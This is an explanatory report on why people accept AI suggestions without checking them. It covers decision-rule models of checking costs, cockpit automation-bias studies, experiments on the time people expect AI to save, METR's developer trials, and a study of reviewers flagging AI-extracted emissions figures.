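# How the convenience of AI suggestions leads people to accept them unchecked

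## Why people check suggestions or let them through

AI systems often make *suggestions*, which are outputs that a person can accept, change or reject before they take effect. For example, an email program drafts a reply, or a code editor proposes the next few lines of a program. This arrangement depends on the person to catch the AI's mistakes. In the 1990s, psychologists began to study how well people do this in aircraft cockpits, and the question now also arises in office work, programming and medicine.

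When a colleague asks whether a meeting can move to Thursday at three, an email program might draft a reply saying that the time is fine, which the recipient can send with one tap. To check the draft, the recipient has to open a calendar, which takes perhaps ten seconds, and type a different reply if there is a clash. The time and mental effort of checking and correcting is the *checking cost*, and the checking itself is *scrutiny*. Sending the draft without looking is *deference*, which means accepting a suggestion without an independent check, whether or not it is right. This does no harm if the recipient is free then, but if not, it is also *overreliance*, which means accepting a wrong suggestion. The opposite mistake, *underreliance*, is rejecting or ignoring a right suggestion, for instance by proposing Friday because of a half-remembered dentist's appointment that is really next week.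 The draft's *fluency*, meaning how smooth, polished and easy to read it is, is the same whether or not the recipient is free, so it is no evidence that the draft is right.

Deference means accepting a suggestion without checking it, and overreliance means accepting one that is wrong, so each can occur without the other. A person who checks a suggested reply against the calendar but looks at the wrong week, and so sends a wrong reply, has overrelied despite trying to check. Someone who accepts a suggestion unchecked has still deferred, even if it happens to be right and no harm results.

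This is why a high acceptance rate, the figure companies can most easily log, proves neither. Suppose two reviewers each see 100 suggestions, of which 95 are right. The first checks them all and rejects only the five wrong ones. The second checks none and rejects five at random. Both have accepted 95 percent, but the first has a *miss rate* (the share of wrong suggestions that a reviewer accepts) of zero. The second will, on average, accept 4.75 of the five wrong suggestions and make 4.75 *false corrections* (changing or rejecting suggestions that were right).

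Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same point in a review of 22 experiments on people who decide with an AI's advice. They distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour an observer can record, and they argue that agreement with the AI does not show whether the person could tell good advice from bad. A researcher has to know which suggestions were wrong to judge that. To detect deference, the researcher also needs some evidence of whether the person checked, such as the seconds spent, the source opened, or an answer recorded before the AI's answer appeared. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used novices, so their results may not apply to doctors or senior engineers.

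### When accepting is the rational choice

It is tempting to treat every unchecked acceptance as a lapse. Some of them are good bargains, at least for the person who accepts. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, make this precise with a model in which a person has two options: accept the AI's answer, or ignore it and solve the task alone. The AI is right with probability P_AI and the person, working alone, with probability P_H. A right answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and solving the task alone takes effort worth λ. The two options then have these expected values:

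Accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

Solve alone: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Turning a wrong answer into a right one is worth γ + β, because the person gains the reward and also escapes the penalty. Setting the first value at or above the second and rearranging gives the rule. The person accepts if

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The last term is how much less accurate than the person the AI can be and still be accepted, because accepting its answer saves effort. With γ = β = 1 and λ = 0.1, the term is 0.05. Someone who would be right 90 percent of the time alone will therefore accept an AI that is right 85 percent of the time. Over 100 tasks, that person makes 15 errors instead of 10. The five extra errors lose two units each, and the effort saved is worth ten units, so at 85 percent the person is exactly indifferent between accepting the AI's answers and working alone.

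Holstein and colleagues stress that a person who knows all the probabilities and calculates correctly will still defer to an AI that is somewhat worse than they are, so people can do this without being lazy or deceived. This discount shrinks as the stakes grow (with γ = β = 10 it is only half a percentage point) and disappears only when λ is zero. An interface can also shrink it through *cognitive forcing*, a step that makes people think before they can accept, such as a delay or a required first answer. Accepting then saves less thinking, because the person has to do some of it either way.

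The model comes from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), which fixes the reward at 1 but otherwise reaches the same rule. In the paper's more extreme example, a person never errs, but solving a case takes effort worth half a unit. If the penalty for an error is 1, that person should accept any suggestion that is at least 75 percent likely to be right. The rule assumes that the person is equally accurate on every case, maximises expected value, and can read the AI's true chance of being right from the confidence that the system displays. The third assumption is a strong one, because an AI can be confident and wrong. The email draft about Thursday comes with no confidence figure, so its reader has to guess P_AI.

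### Adding the option to check

The model also leaves out the option of checking a suggestion, which is what most reviewers do, or are supposed to do. The recipient of the email draft, for example, could sensibly glance at the calendar instead of either sending the draft unchecked or writing a reply from scratch. This report adds the following extension to Holstein and colleagues' model.

Let a check cost c, and let d be the chance that it finds and fixes an error if there is one. The check changes the outcome only when the suggestion is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − P_AI, and when the check succeeds. Each rescue is worth γ + β. So a check pays when

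(1 − P_AI) × d × (γ + β) > c

Suppose the person who was indifferent at 85 percent can run a check that catches 80 percent of errors and takes 0.05 in effort, half as much as solving the task. The left side is then 0.15 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.24, almost five times the effort of checking, so checking is better than either accepting the suggestion blindly or working alone. An easy, effective check therefore removes much of the two-option model's justification for accepting suggestions unchecked.

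With the same numbers, though, a calculating reviewer stops checking once the AI's accuracy reaches a little under 97 percent, because checking is no longer worth the effort. At 90 percent accuracy, the reviewer checks the suggestions and misses two of the ten errors in every hundred. At 97 percent, the reviewer accepts every suggestion unchecked and misses all three errors. The miss rate rises from 20 to 100 percent, and the final work is slightly worse even though the AI is much better. At 99 percent, the reviewer still doesn't check, but the final work is better again because it has only one error per hundred suggestions.

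A check can also do damage. If it turns a right suggestion into a wrong one with probability f, the condition becomes

[(1 − P_AI) × d − P_AI × f] × (γ + β) > c

The harm from checking grows with the AI's accuracy, because there are more right suggestions to change by mistake and fewer wrong ones to correct. With the AI that is right 97 percent of the time, even a one percent chance of changing a right answer to a wrong one adds about one error per hundred suggestions, while checking corrects 2.4.

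People can check more or less thoroughly, which an all-or-nothing rule ignores. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes early checking as catching the obvious errors, while deeper checking means redoing a calculation, comparing outside sources or asking an expert, which takes increasing effort. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how long a worker chooses to check. In that model, workers always check less when they believe the error rate is lower, but should stop checking altogether only when the rate falls below a threshold. The model also predicts that among workers who judge the error rate correctly and still check, a better AI shortens the work but does not reduce the errors that escape. This follows if each extra minute catches the same fraction of the remaining errors. The worker then stops when the errors probably left are not worth another minute, and the number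 left at that point is the same however many there were at the start. Under other assumptions about how checking finds errors, the share that escapes changes as the AI improves, so the prediction is sensitive to that assumption. The paper tested two of its other predictions, but with AI reviewers, not people.

When AI suggestions are hard to check, people can rely on them too little as easily as they can defer to them. In *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), readers of AI output can ignore it, trust it or verify it. Once checking takes more than a certain amount of effort, verifying is never strictly the best option, and readers choose between trusting and ignoring. Those who think poorly of the AI will then discard correct answers unread.

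### Whose reward and whose penalty

In all of these calculations, γ and β stand for what the reviewer personally gains by being right and loses by being wrong. Both may be very small for someone who approves drafts all day, while the patient or customer affected by the decision may have far more to lose.

Suppose that an AI is right 99 percent of the time and that a check, as before, takes effort valued at 0.05 and catches 80 percent of errors. A reviewer with personal stakes of 2 expects the check to return 0.016, which is less than the effort, and skips it. For a patient with stakes of 200 in the same decision, the check is worth 1.6, or 32 times the effort. Skipping it is reasonable given the reviewer's own stakes but plainly bad for the patient. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models this difference by giving the worker and the institution separate utilities. Holstein and colleagues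 are concerned about medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, because heavy caseloads keep effort burdensome and performance incentives may not reflect the value of independent judgement.

Some early evidence from aviation partly fits this account. In simulated flights with automated aids, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, found that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors. But imposing accountability on pilots as an experimental condition made no significant difference, so telling people they are accountable is evidently not the same as making them feel it. The link between pilots' own sense of accountability and double-checking may also simply reflect conscientiousness, since conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and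 check more.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

Mosier and colleagues also gave an early definition of *automation bias*. They applied the term to errors that people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", and divided those errors into two kinds. A commission error is wrongly following an automated directive, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because the computer reports a fire in it. An omission error is failing to notice or act on a problem because the automation did not flag it. Later writers use the term more loosely. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) uses it for the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. In what follows, it means the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. By that definition, the person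 who accepts the 85 percent AI to save effort shows no automation bias, because they weigh the evidence correctly and decide that the improvement isn't worth the effort.

The clearest early numbers come from an experiment with 80 undergraduates, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this half that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Over all 100 events, however,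 the students with the aid did better, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap in missed events as a reason for alarm about cockpit design.

### Effort, attention or belief

The students could have seen that the directive was wrong by glancing at the gauges. There are three main possible explanations for why they followed it anyway, and these matter beyond the cockpit because each calls for a different remedy.

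The decision rule formalises the *saved effort* explanation, in which people skip a check because it takes more effort than they expect it to be worth. If that is right, they should check more when checking gets easier or when they have more at stake, and they should rarely accept suggestions unchecked when checking takes almost no effort.

In *failing attention*, the reviewer means to check and makes no decision to save effort, but is distracted or has grown less alert after a long run of correct suggestions. Misses should then become more common as workload and time on the task increase. Higher stakes may help little, because people cannot decide to notice what they have stopped looking at. Romeo and Conti report from earlier reviews that automation bias is more closely tied to mental load than to multitasking itself, and that it also occurs when people have only one task.

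The third possible reason is *belief*. The reviewer may think the source is reliable, or take fluent wording as a sign of truth. Belief is easiest to identify when a person sees contrary evidence and sets it aside. It may also have a milder effect. When the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' cockpit study explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues that had not been there, as if their expectations had supplied the evidence.

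The explanations overlap, which makes them hard to test. Belief in the AI raises the P_AI that a person plugs into the rule, and so lowers the apparent value of a check. From outside, a reviewer who trusts the AI can therefore look the same as one who is saving effort. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) combines the two in one process, in which people examine an aid's output when they doubt it and avoid mental effort when they can. The difficulty of checking is also linked to belief, since Romeo and Conti note that undue trust becomes more likely as verification gets harder. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause for errors that several mechanisms can produce, and steers organisations towards training and new procedures, which do not address all of those mechanisms.

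Skitka tried to separate two of the possible explanations: the students never looked at the gauges, which she called short-circuited analysis, or they looked and discounted what they saw. She gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a flight computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges point to the other, and stated how reliable each source was. Across 18 versions, the students showed no overall preference for the computer. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01, although some individuals leaned consistently one way or the other. A version about a car's warning system, with 69 students, averaged −0.01. Skitka concluded that people follow bad directives because they fail to look. The decision rule predicts the same result when λ is zero, because both readings are on the page, so looking takes no effort and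 people pick the source that is more likely to be right. But the students were given reliability figures at a desk, while a busy operator has to form an impression of reliability, so belief may influence people more in practice than it could in the scenarios.

The simulator data do not settle why people let suggestions through. On average, the students thought that the aid's directives were right 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94, so overestimating its accuracy cannot fully explain why they followed it. Students without the aid caught 97 percent of the events that it failed to flag, which gives a rough idea of how reliable checking the instruments was. Under the rule, someone who believed those two figures should follow the aid without checking only if the effort saved was worth at least 15 percent of what was at stake. Even the effort of a glance could be worth that much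 to these students, who were undergraduates earning course credit and had very little at stake. However, students with the aid did not report trying less hard than those without it. Those who followed more of the bad directives were more likely to say that the aid made them more accurate (a correlation of 0.59) and that it let them off-load responsibility (0.66), but Skitka asked only 39 people, and only afterwards.

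A second simulator study, with 144 students, suggests that the two kinds of error have partly different causes. Students who had learned about both kinds beforehand followed fewer bad directives than students given ordinary training (an average of 2.59 of six, compared with 3.84), but they missed just as many unannounced events. The cockpit studies don't show whether fluent writing makes people more likely to accept suggestions, because the aid's messages were short prompts about gauges and waypoints, with hardly any prose.

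## How much time people expect AI to save, and how much it saves

Under the decision rule, people accept an AI's answer partly because it saves them effort worth λ. But they have to decide before they know how much they will save. If they guess too high, they may use AI when they would be better off working alone. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well people guess, in three studies with 2,691 participants. They preregistered all three, recording their plans in advance.

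The studies used 12 types of task, each in an easy and a harder version, and all 24 tasks were short enough to finish alone in under five minutes. One easy task was to add 27 and 56, and its harder version was to add seven numbers. In other tasks, participants had to name one Olympic medallist or five, or review a water bottle in one sentence or five. The AI was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in a chat window below the answer box.

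In the first study, 498 people did four tasks each and could use the chatbot or ignore it. A separate group only read the tasks and said whether they would prefer to do each one alone or with AI. That group chose AI for 33 percent of the tasks, but the people who did the tasks used it on 47 percent. The gap was wider on the easy tasks (20 percent against 38) than on the harder ones (46 against 57). Almost nobody in the group that only read the tasks wanted AI's help to find another word for "enjoy", but 54 percent of the people given that task used AI. More than a fifth used it to work out which day comes two days after Monday.

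Comparing separate groups like this is called a between-subjects design. Yu and colleagues chose it because people who have just said they would work alone might then do so to be consistent. They had another reason in their second study, which timed people, because anyone who had already studied a task to predict how long it would take would have a head start on it. But the results describe averages, so they can't show that any particular person misjudged their own behaviour.

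Different definitions may also explain part of the gap between 33 and 47 percent. The predicting group said which method they would prefer, while the researchers counted anyone who sent even one prompt as using AI. Some participants worked out their own answer and used the chatbot only to double-check it or out of curiosity. They counted as AI users, although someone who preferred to work alone might have done much the same.

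### Fifty-six seconds expected, seven and a half saved

In the second study, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take and how much mental effort they would need, with and without the chatbot. Another 1,001 people did the tasks, randomly assigned to work alone or to prompt the chatbot at least once. Participants rated effort on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
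| Predicted time | 99.0 s | 43.3 s | 55.7 s |
| Actual time | 93.7 s | 86.2 s | 7.5 s |
| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People predicted accurately how long they would take alone, but using AI took them twice as long as they expected. The measured saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so there may have been no saving. AI made people ten seconds slower on the easy tasks (70.2 seconds against 60.2). It sped up six of the 24 tasks, five of which were harder versions, such as editing a long text or adding seven numbers.

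The optimism seems to be mostly about AI rather than help in general. When the researchers described the helper as another participant who was highly intelligent, people expected to save only about 11 seconds.

But AI did save effort, about two-thirds as much as people expected. This matters because λ measures effort as well as time. Someone who saves no time by having a chatbot write a thank-you note may still be glad not to have to think of the words. In the first study, people who used AI reported slightly more effort than people who worked alone (2.11 against 1.99), but they had chosen to use it, perhaps for the tasks they found hardest. The second study is a better guide because it used random assignment.

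In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, a companion study with 1,237 people, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) again found that participants greatly underestimated how long they would take with AI. The researchers suggest that people may also make this mistake because they confuse effort with time, so a task that feels easy doesn't feel long.

People spent most of the time dealing with the chatbot. In the main paper's second study, they spent an average of 48.7 seconds on the prompt and 37.6 seconds on everything after the answer arrived. The first figure must include reading the task, which people working alone also have to do, and the second includes entering the answer. Waiting added little time, since GPT-4o took an average of 2.89 seconds to reply in the companion study. People who pasted the instructions straight into the chat took 66.2 seconds in total,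 compared with 102.0 for those who wrote their own prompts.

Sometimes the AI's answer itself slowed people down. One task in the companion study gave people a short logical argument and asked them to construct a similar one about a pot of water on a stove. GPT-4o tended to give long answers that used symbols, and people spent almost two minutes longer on its answer than on their prompt. One participant told it that the answer was "getting a bit abstruse" and asked for something simpler. People had predicted that AI would save them more than two minutes on this task, but they took nearly two minutes longer with it than without it.

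### What two tasks with AI did to the next choice

The third study, with 592 people, suggests that trying the AI doesn't lead people to correct their guesses about how much time it saves, at least not straight away. The researchers assigned some people to do two tasks with AI and others to do two alone, while a control group only filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could use the chatbot if they liked. People who had started with AI used it on 44.5 percent of these tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had started alone. Starting alone made no significant difference compared with the questionnaire, so the change in behaviour came from using AI.

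Those who had started with AI also agreed less that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues warn that this impression could reinforce itself. A person uses AI because it seems quick, finds it easy, takes that as a sign that it was quick, and uses it again. They never time themselves doing the same task alone, so nothing corrects the impression. If they also lose practice, they may become slower at working alone, and AI would then save them the time they had imagined it did.

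However, the study lasted only one session, and the researchers measured people's choices immediately after the first two tasks. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effect may be inertia. One participant used AI for the later tasks "because I was already using the chatbot", a reason that probably wouldn't apply the next day. The researchers also asked about speed only after people had made their choices, so some participants may have been justifying what they had just done. A study that ran for weeks and asked people what they expected before each task could show how much of the effect comes from habit and how much from the belief that AI is faster.

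### Programmers who felt faster

The participants in these studies did trivial tasks for a survey. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar mistake among professionals doing their own work. They ran a trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with 16 programmers and 246 tasks that took about two hours each. The programmers had worked on the software for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

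Beforehand, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The study had only 16 participants, but the same people made the forecasts and did the work, which avoids the main weakness of Yu and colleagues' design.

AI could have slowed the programmers down on average and still sped up most of the tasks. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. *Counting the Bandages* reanalysed the data and found that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of the tasks.

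After the trial, 69 percent of the programmers kept using Cursor, the code editor that supplied most of the AI help. Becker and colleagues doubt that the programmers did so only because they misjudged how AI affected their time. Some said working with AI took less effort, although one noticed no difference.

The trial is now dated, because it tested the models of early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began that August and which covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had been in the first trial now took 18 percent *less* time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 newcomers took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

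METR (2026) thinks programmers probably gain more than this, and that the experiment missed the people and tasks that gain most. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some programmers now worked on one task while AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, worked on another, so they found it hard to say how long either had taken.

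In METR's survey of 349 technical workers (2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR is wary of such answers because the programmers in its first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey. METR (2026) also analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with a coding agent, and estimated that the agent made them between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on those tasks. This probably overstates what they gained, partly because people choose AI for work that suits it and use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

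The newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids that problem by giving everyone the same task of making a program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using an older model, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. The experiment compared two AIs, so it can't show how much time either saves over working without AI. Programmers are very probably faster with AI now than they were in early 2025, but nobody has a good measurement of how much they still overestimate the gain.

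Some of the time AI saves also turns into work for other people. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found, in data from 718 firms, that coding agents made programmers more productive, but that reviews of their code took longer and more of it needed revision.

### Whether people who overestimate the savings check less

These experiments give fairly good evidence that the time people expect to save influences whether they use AI at all. In Yu and colleagues' third study, speed was a major reason people gave both for using the chatbot and for not using it. But the experiments don't show that people who use AI to save time also accept its answers unchecked, which is a separate decision.

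In the extended model from the previous section, whether a check is worthwhile doesn't depend on λ. Someone who believes that AI saves a minute when it saves none will ask it too often, but that belief gives them no more reason to trust what it says.

Yu and colleagues did not measure checking either. They did not plant wrong answers, and before comparing times they removed incorrect and careless responses, which were 2.3 percent of those given with AI and 4.7 percent of those without. People could have spent the 37.6 seconds after the answer arrived reading carefully or typing. The participants who consulted the chatbot to double-check their own answers were, if anything, checking more.

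METR's first trial is better evidence, and it suggests the opposite. The programmers overestimated the time they were saving, but they accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and 75 percent said they read every line of code it wrote. Screen recordings show that they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The claim about reading every line is self-reported, and these programmers had reputations to protect on projects with strict standards, so others may well be less careful (programmers do sometimes accept code without inspecting it). Still, people can overestimate how much time AI saves them while being quite sceptical of the quality of its work.

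Expecting AI to save time could be indirectly linked to checking its answers less. In Yu and colleagues' first study, people with a more favourable attitude to AI used it more, and if they also think it is more accurate, they have less reason to check. Someone who planned an afternoon expecting AI to save time might also skip the check to catch up when it doesn't. To test either idea, researchers would have to vary how much time people expect to save, plant errors in the answers, and record who finds them. Measuring only time would be misleading because, as *Counting the Bandages* points out, a skipped check is counted as time saved.

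### What a faster interface would change

A faster model would have saved Yu and colleagues' participants very little, because they waited only about three seconds for it. An interface that needed no prompt could save much more. Without the 48.7 seconds of prompting, the task would take 37.6 seconds with AI and 93.7 alone, a saving of 56 seconds, almost exactly what people had predicted. The real saving would be smaller, since people would still have to read the task. But many tools already offer suggestions without a prompt, such as the email draft about Thursday or the next line of code in an editor.

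With tools like these, people's expectations may be roughly right, and the ten-second penalty on easy tasks could disappear. A check would then take up a larger share of the task time. Ten seconds spent looking at a calendar is about 12 percent of an 86-second task, but 27 percent of one that takes 37.6 seconds. By the rule, this should make no difference, because the check takes as long as before and finds just as many errors. None of these experiments varied response speed, so they don't show whether people in a hurry see it that way.

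## Reviewing AI figures when a correction takes an extra step

Correcting an AI suggestion often takes more effort than accepting it, even after someone has found the error. The recipient of the email draft about Thursday, for example, still has to write a different reply after spotting a clash. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small difference in effort like this makes people let more errors through.

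Their 2,784 US-based participants read tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, such as 533 tonnes for a company's Scope 3 emissions in 2020, and participants had to mark the figure as correct or incorrect. (Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other emissions along its value chain.) The researchers had actually written the figures themselves to control which were wrong, copying the kinds of error that language models had made on such tables in an earlier project.

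The researchers varied three things at random. Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, while the others only had to click. Half saw correct figures in their first three tables, and the others saw three wrong ones. Half could also win a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 pay, by finishing among the most accurate 10 percent. Combining these conditions gives eight groups in a factorial design, which lets researchers measure the effect of each change separately and see whether one change alters the effect of another.

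Everyone reviewed ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results. The AI's figure was wrong in four of those tables and right in three. The researchers measured how many figures people flagged as incorrect, the miss rate, the rate of false corrections, and accuracy (the share of the seven figures that a person judged correctly). Flagging a wrong figure counted as a success whatever value the person then typed.

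### Fewer misses or fewer false alarms

People who had to type in a correction flagged fewer figures. They accepted more wrong figures but also made fewer false corrections. In the preprint, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) reported overall accuracy of 68 percent with the typing step and 66 percent without it (p = 0.028). When they adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent in regression models, the difference was no longer significant. So the extra step did not make the reviews less accurate overall, and may have made them slightly more accurate. Readers of the 2026 version's abstract could miss this, because Beck and colleagues mention the extra errors that people accepted there but not the false corrections that they avoided.

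The typing step's effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. With four wrong figures and three right ones, accuracy stays the same if the false correction rate falls by four points for every three points that the miss rate rises. Most AIs that people would use at work are wrong much less often than this. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time and people behaved in the same way, the typing step would improve accuracy by more, because there would be far more right figures to protect. The step could still do more harm than good if a missed error were much more harmful than a false correction.

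### Willingness to flag and ability to detect

It may seem odd that people can miss more errors without getting any worse at the task. Suppose that a reviewer sees 100 wrong figures and 100 right ones, and that each figure looks wrong, doubtful or fine to them. These counts are invented:

| How the figure looks | Wrong figures | Right figures | If flagging takes one click | If flagging also means typing |
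|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60 | 20 | Flags | Flags |
| Doubtful | 20 | 20 | Flags | Accepts |
| Fine | 20 | 60 | Accepts | Accepts |

When flagging takes one click, the reviewer flags 80 of the 100 wrong figures and 40 of the 100 right ones. The miss rate is 20 percent, the false correction rate is 40 percent, and 140 of the 200 judgements are correct. When flagging also means typing, the reviewer flags 60 wrong figures and 20 right ones. The miss rate doubles to 40 percent and the false correction rate halves to 20 percent, but 140 judgements are still correct. The figures look the same as before, so the reviewer can still tell right from wrong equally well and is only less willing to flag. Psychologists call the ability to tell right from wrong *sensitivity* and the threshold for flagging the *criterion*.

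The decision rule from the first section can be adapted to show why the threshold moves. Let p be the chance, in the reviewer's eyes, that a figure is wrong, and let t be the effort of typing a new value. As before, a correct judgement earns γ and an incorrect one costs β. Flagging is worth p × γ − (1 − p) × β − t, and accepting is worth (1 − p) × γ − p × β. The reviewer should therefore flag the figure only if

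p > 1/2 + t/(2(γ + β))

If t is zero, the threshold is one half. The doubtful figures in the table are as likely to be right as wrong, so the reviewer loses nothing by flagging them. If flagging requires any typing, accepting them becomes the better choice. With γ = β = 1 and t = 0.2, the reviewer flags only figures that are more than 55 percent likely to be wrong.

Comparing odds is one way to measure a reviewer's ability to tell wrong figures from right ones separately from their willingness to flag figures. When flagging takes one click, the invented reviewer's odds of flagging a wrong figure are 80 to 20, or 4, and the odds of flagging a right one are 40 to 60, or two-thirds, a ratio of six. With the typing step, the odds fall to 1.5 for wrong figures and 0.25 for right ones, but the ratio is still six. If the reviewer had become worse at telling the figures apart, the ratio would have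 fallen.

Beck's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), gives estimates that allow the same comparison for the real participants. Among people who had no bonus and had started with three right figures, the typing step cut the odds of flagging a right figure by 21 percent and the odds of flagging a wrong one by about 10 percent, though the second estimate was not statistically significant. The ratio therefore rose, if anything, and there is no sign that typing made people worse at detecting errors.

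These estimates also weaken the case that people were saving effort. The most certain result is the fall in false corrections, which has another possible explanation. To type the right value, people have to find it in the table, and some may then discover that the AI's figure was correct. The typing step would then work as a second check. Unlike saved effort, a second check would not explain why people also accepted more wrong figures, but that increase is less certain.

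Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could flag errors and another correct them, so that people don't make extra work for themselves by flagging. Based on their results, this would probably catch more errors but also produce more false alarms, which the second group would have to sort out.

### Errors that people could not recognise

How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. They flagged 82 percent of figures with a spelling error, such as confused digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong table cell, which belonged to another year or scope. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

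People had even more trouble with a table from the technology company BlackBerry. The suggested figure was right, but only 21 percent judged it correctly, which required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. This was apparently one of the three right figures that counted towards the results. If so, it alone put the average false correction rate at 26 percent or more (79 percent divided by three). The fall in false corrections may therefore be due in large part to how people handled one unusual table.

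People who don't know a rule can look at a figure for a long time and still get it wrong, so we don't need saved effort or trust in AI to explain these mistakes. Even a willing reviewer would have gained little by checking these tables.

Time spent on the task gives some evidence that other people did not look hard enough. In Beck's estimates, the odds of missing an error were 42 to 48 percent lower in each of the three slower quarters of participants than in the fastest quarter. Among those three quarters, extra time made little difference. Beck did not control how long people took, so the slower ones may have been more careful or more capable in other ways.

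### A bonus and a bad start made no difference

The bonus for accuracy had no significant effect on any of the four measures, although it should have made people accept fewer wrong figures if they were accepting them to save effort. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. The last two reasons are convincing, because an average participant had a one in ten chance of winning £0.75, which is worth 7.5 pence, or less than a penny per table. The result is therefore little evidence of how larger rewards would work, and other researchers have changed reviewers' behaviour with bonuses aimed at more specific actions.

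One result in the dissertation doesn't fit the saved-effort account well. People who had both the bonus and the typing step flagged significantly fewer figures than the separate effects of each would predict. Under the decision rule, the effort of typing should matter less when the stakes are higher. Beck finds the result hard to interpret, and it may be due to chance, since he tested many combinations.

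The accuracy of the first three figures had no clear effect either. People who had just seen three wrong figures were about as likely to accept the next wrong one as people who had seen three right ones. This counts against the idea that reviewers quickly form a belief about an AI from its record and then rely on that belief. But Beck and colleagues don't describe giving participants any feedback, so people could lose faith in the AI only if they spotted the early errors themselves. They may also have judged each figure afresh, or arrived with opinions about AI that were too firm to change after three tables.

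### What sceptics did differently

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. In Beck's estimates, people at or above the median for favourability had 28 percent lower odds of flagging a wrong figure than people below it, and 11 percent lower odds of flagging a right one. The ratio of the first odds to the second was also about a fifth lower, so people who liked AI were both less willing to flag its figures and somewhat worse at telling which were wrong.

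Sceptics' vigilance also led to more false corrections, and whether it is worthwhile again depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that people who like AI miss a third of the wrong figures and falsely correct a third of the right ones, roughly in line with the other results. Beck's odds then imply that sceptics miss about 27 percent and falsely correct about 36 percent. Sceptics would then be more accurate only if more than about 28 percent of the AI's figures were wrong. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, they would be about two percentage points less accurate, although they would still catch more of its errors.

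Beck and colleagues call attitudes to AI the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. But in the dissertation's estimates, speed and one ethnicity category were both more strongly linked to missed errors than attitudes were. More importantly, researchers can't assign attitudes at random. People who distrust AI may also be more careful readers in general, so this part of the study can't show that belief in AI causes people to miss errors.

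### The same wrong mark with two labels

An experiment on teachers avoids this problem by varying the source of a suggestion while keeping the effort the same. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to grade one piece of student work in their own subject. The work came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Teachers were randomly assigned to read that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system.

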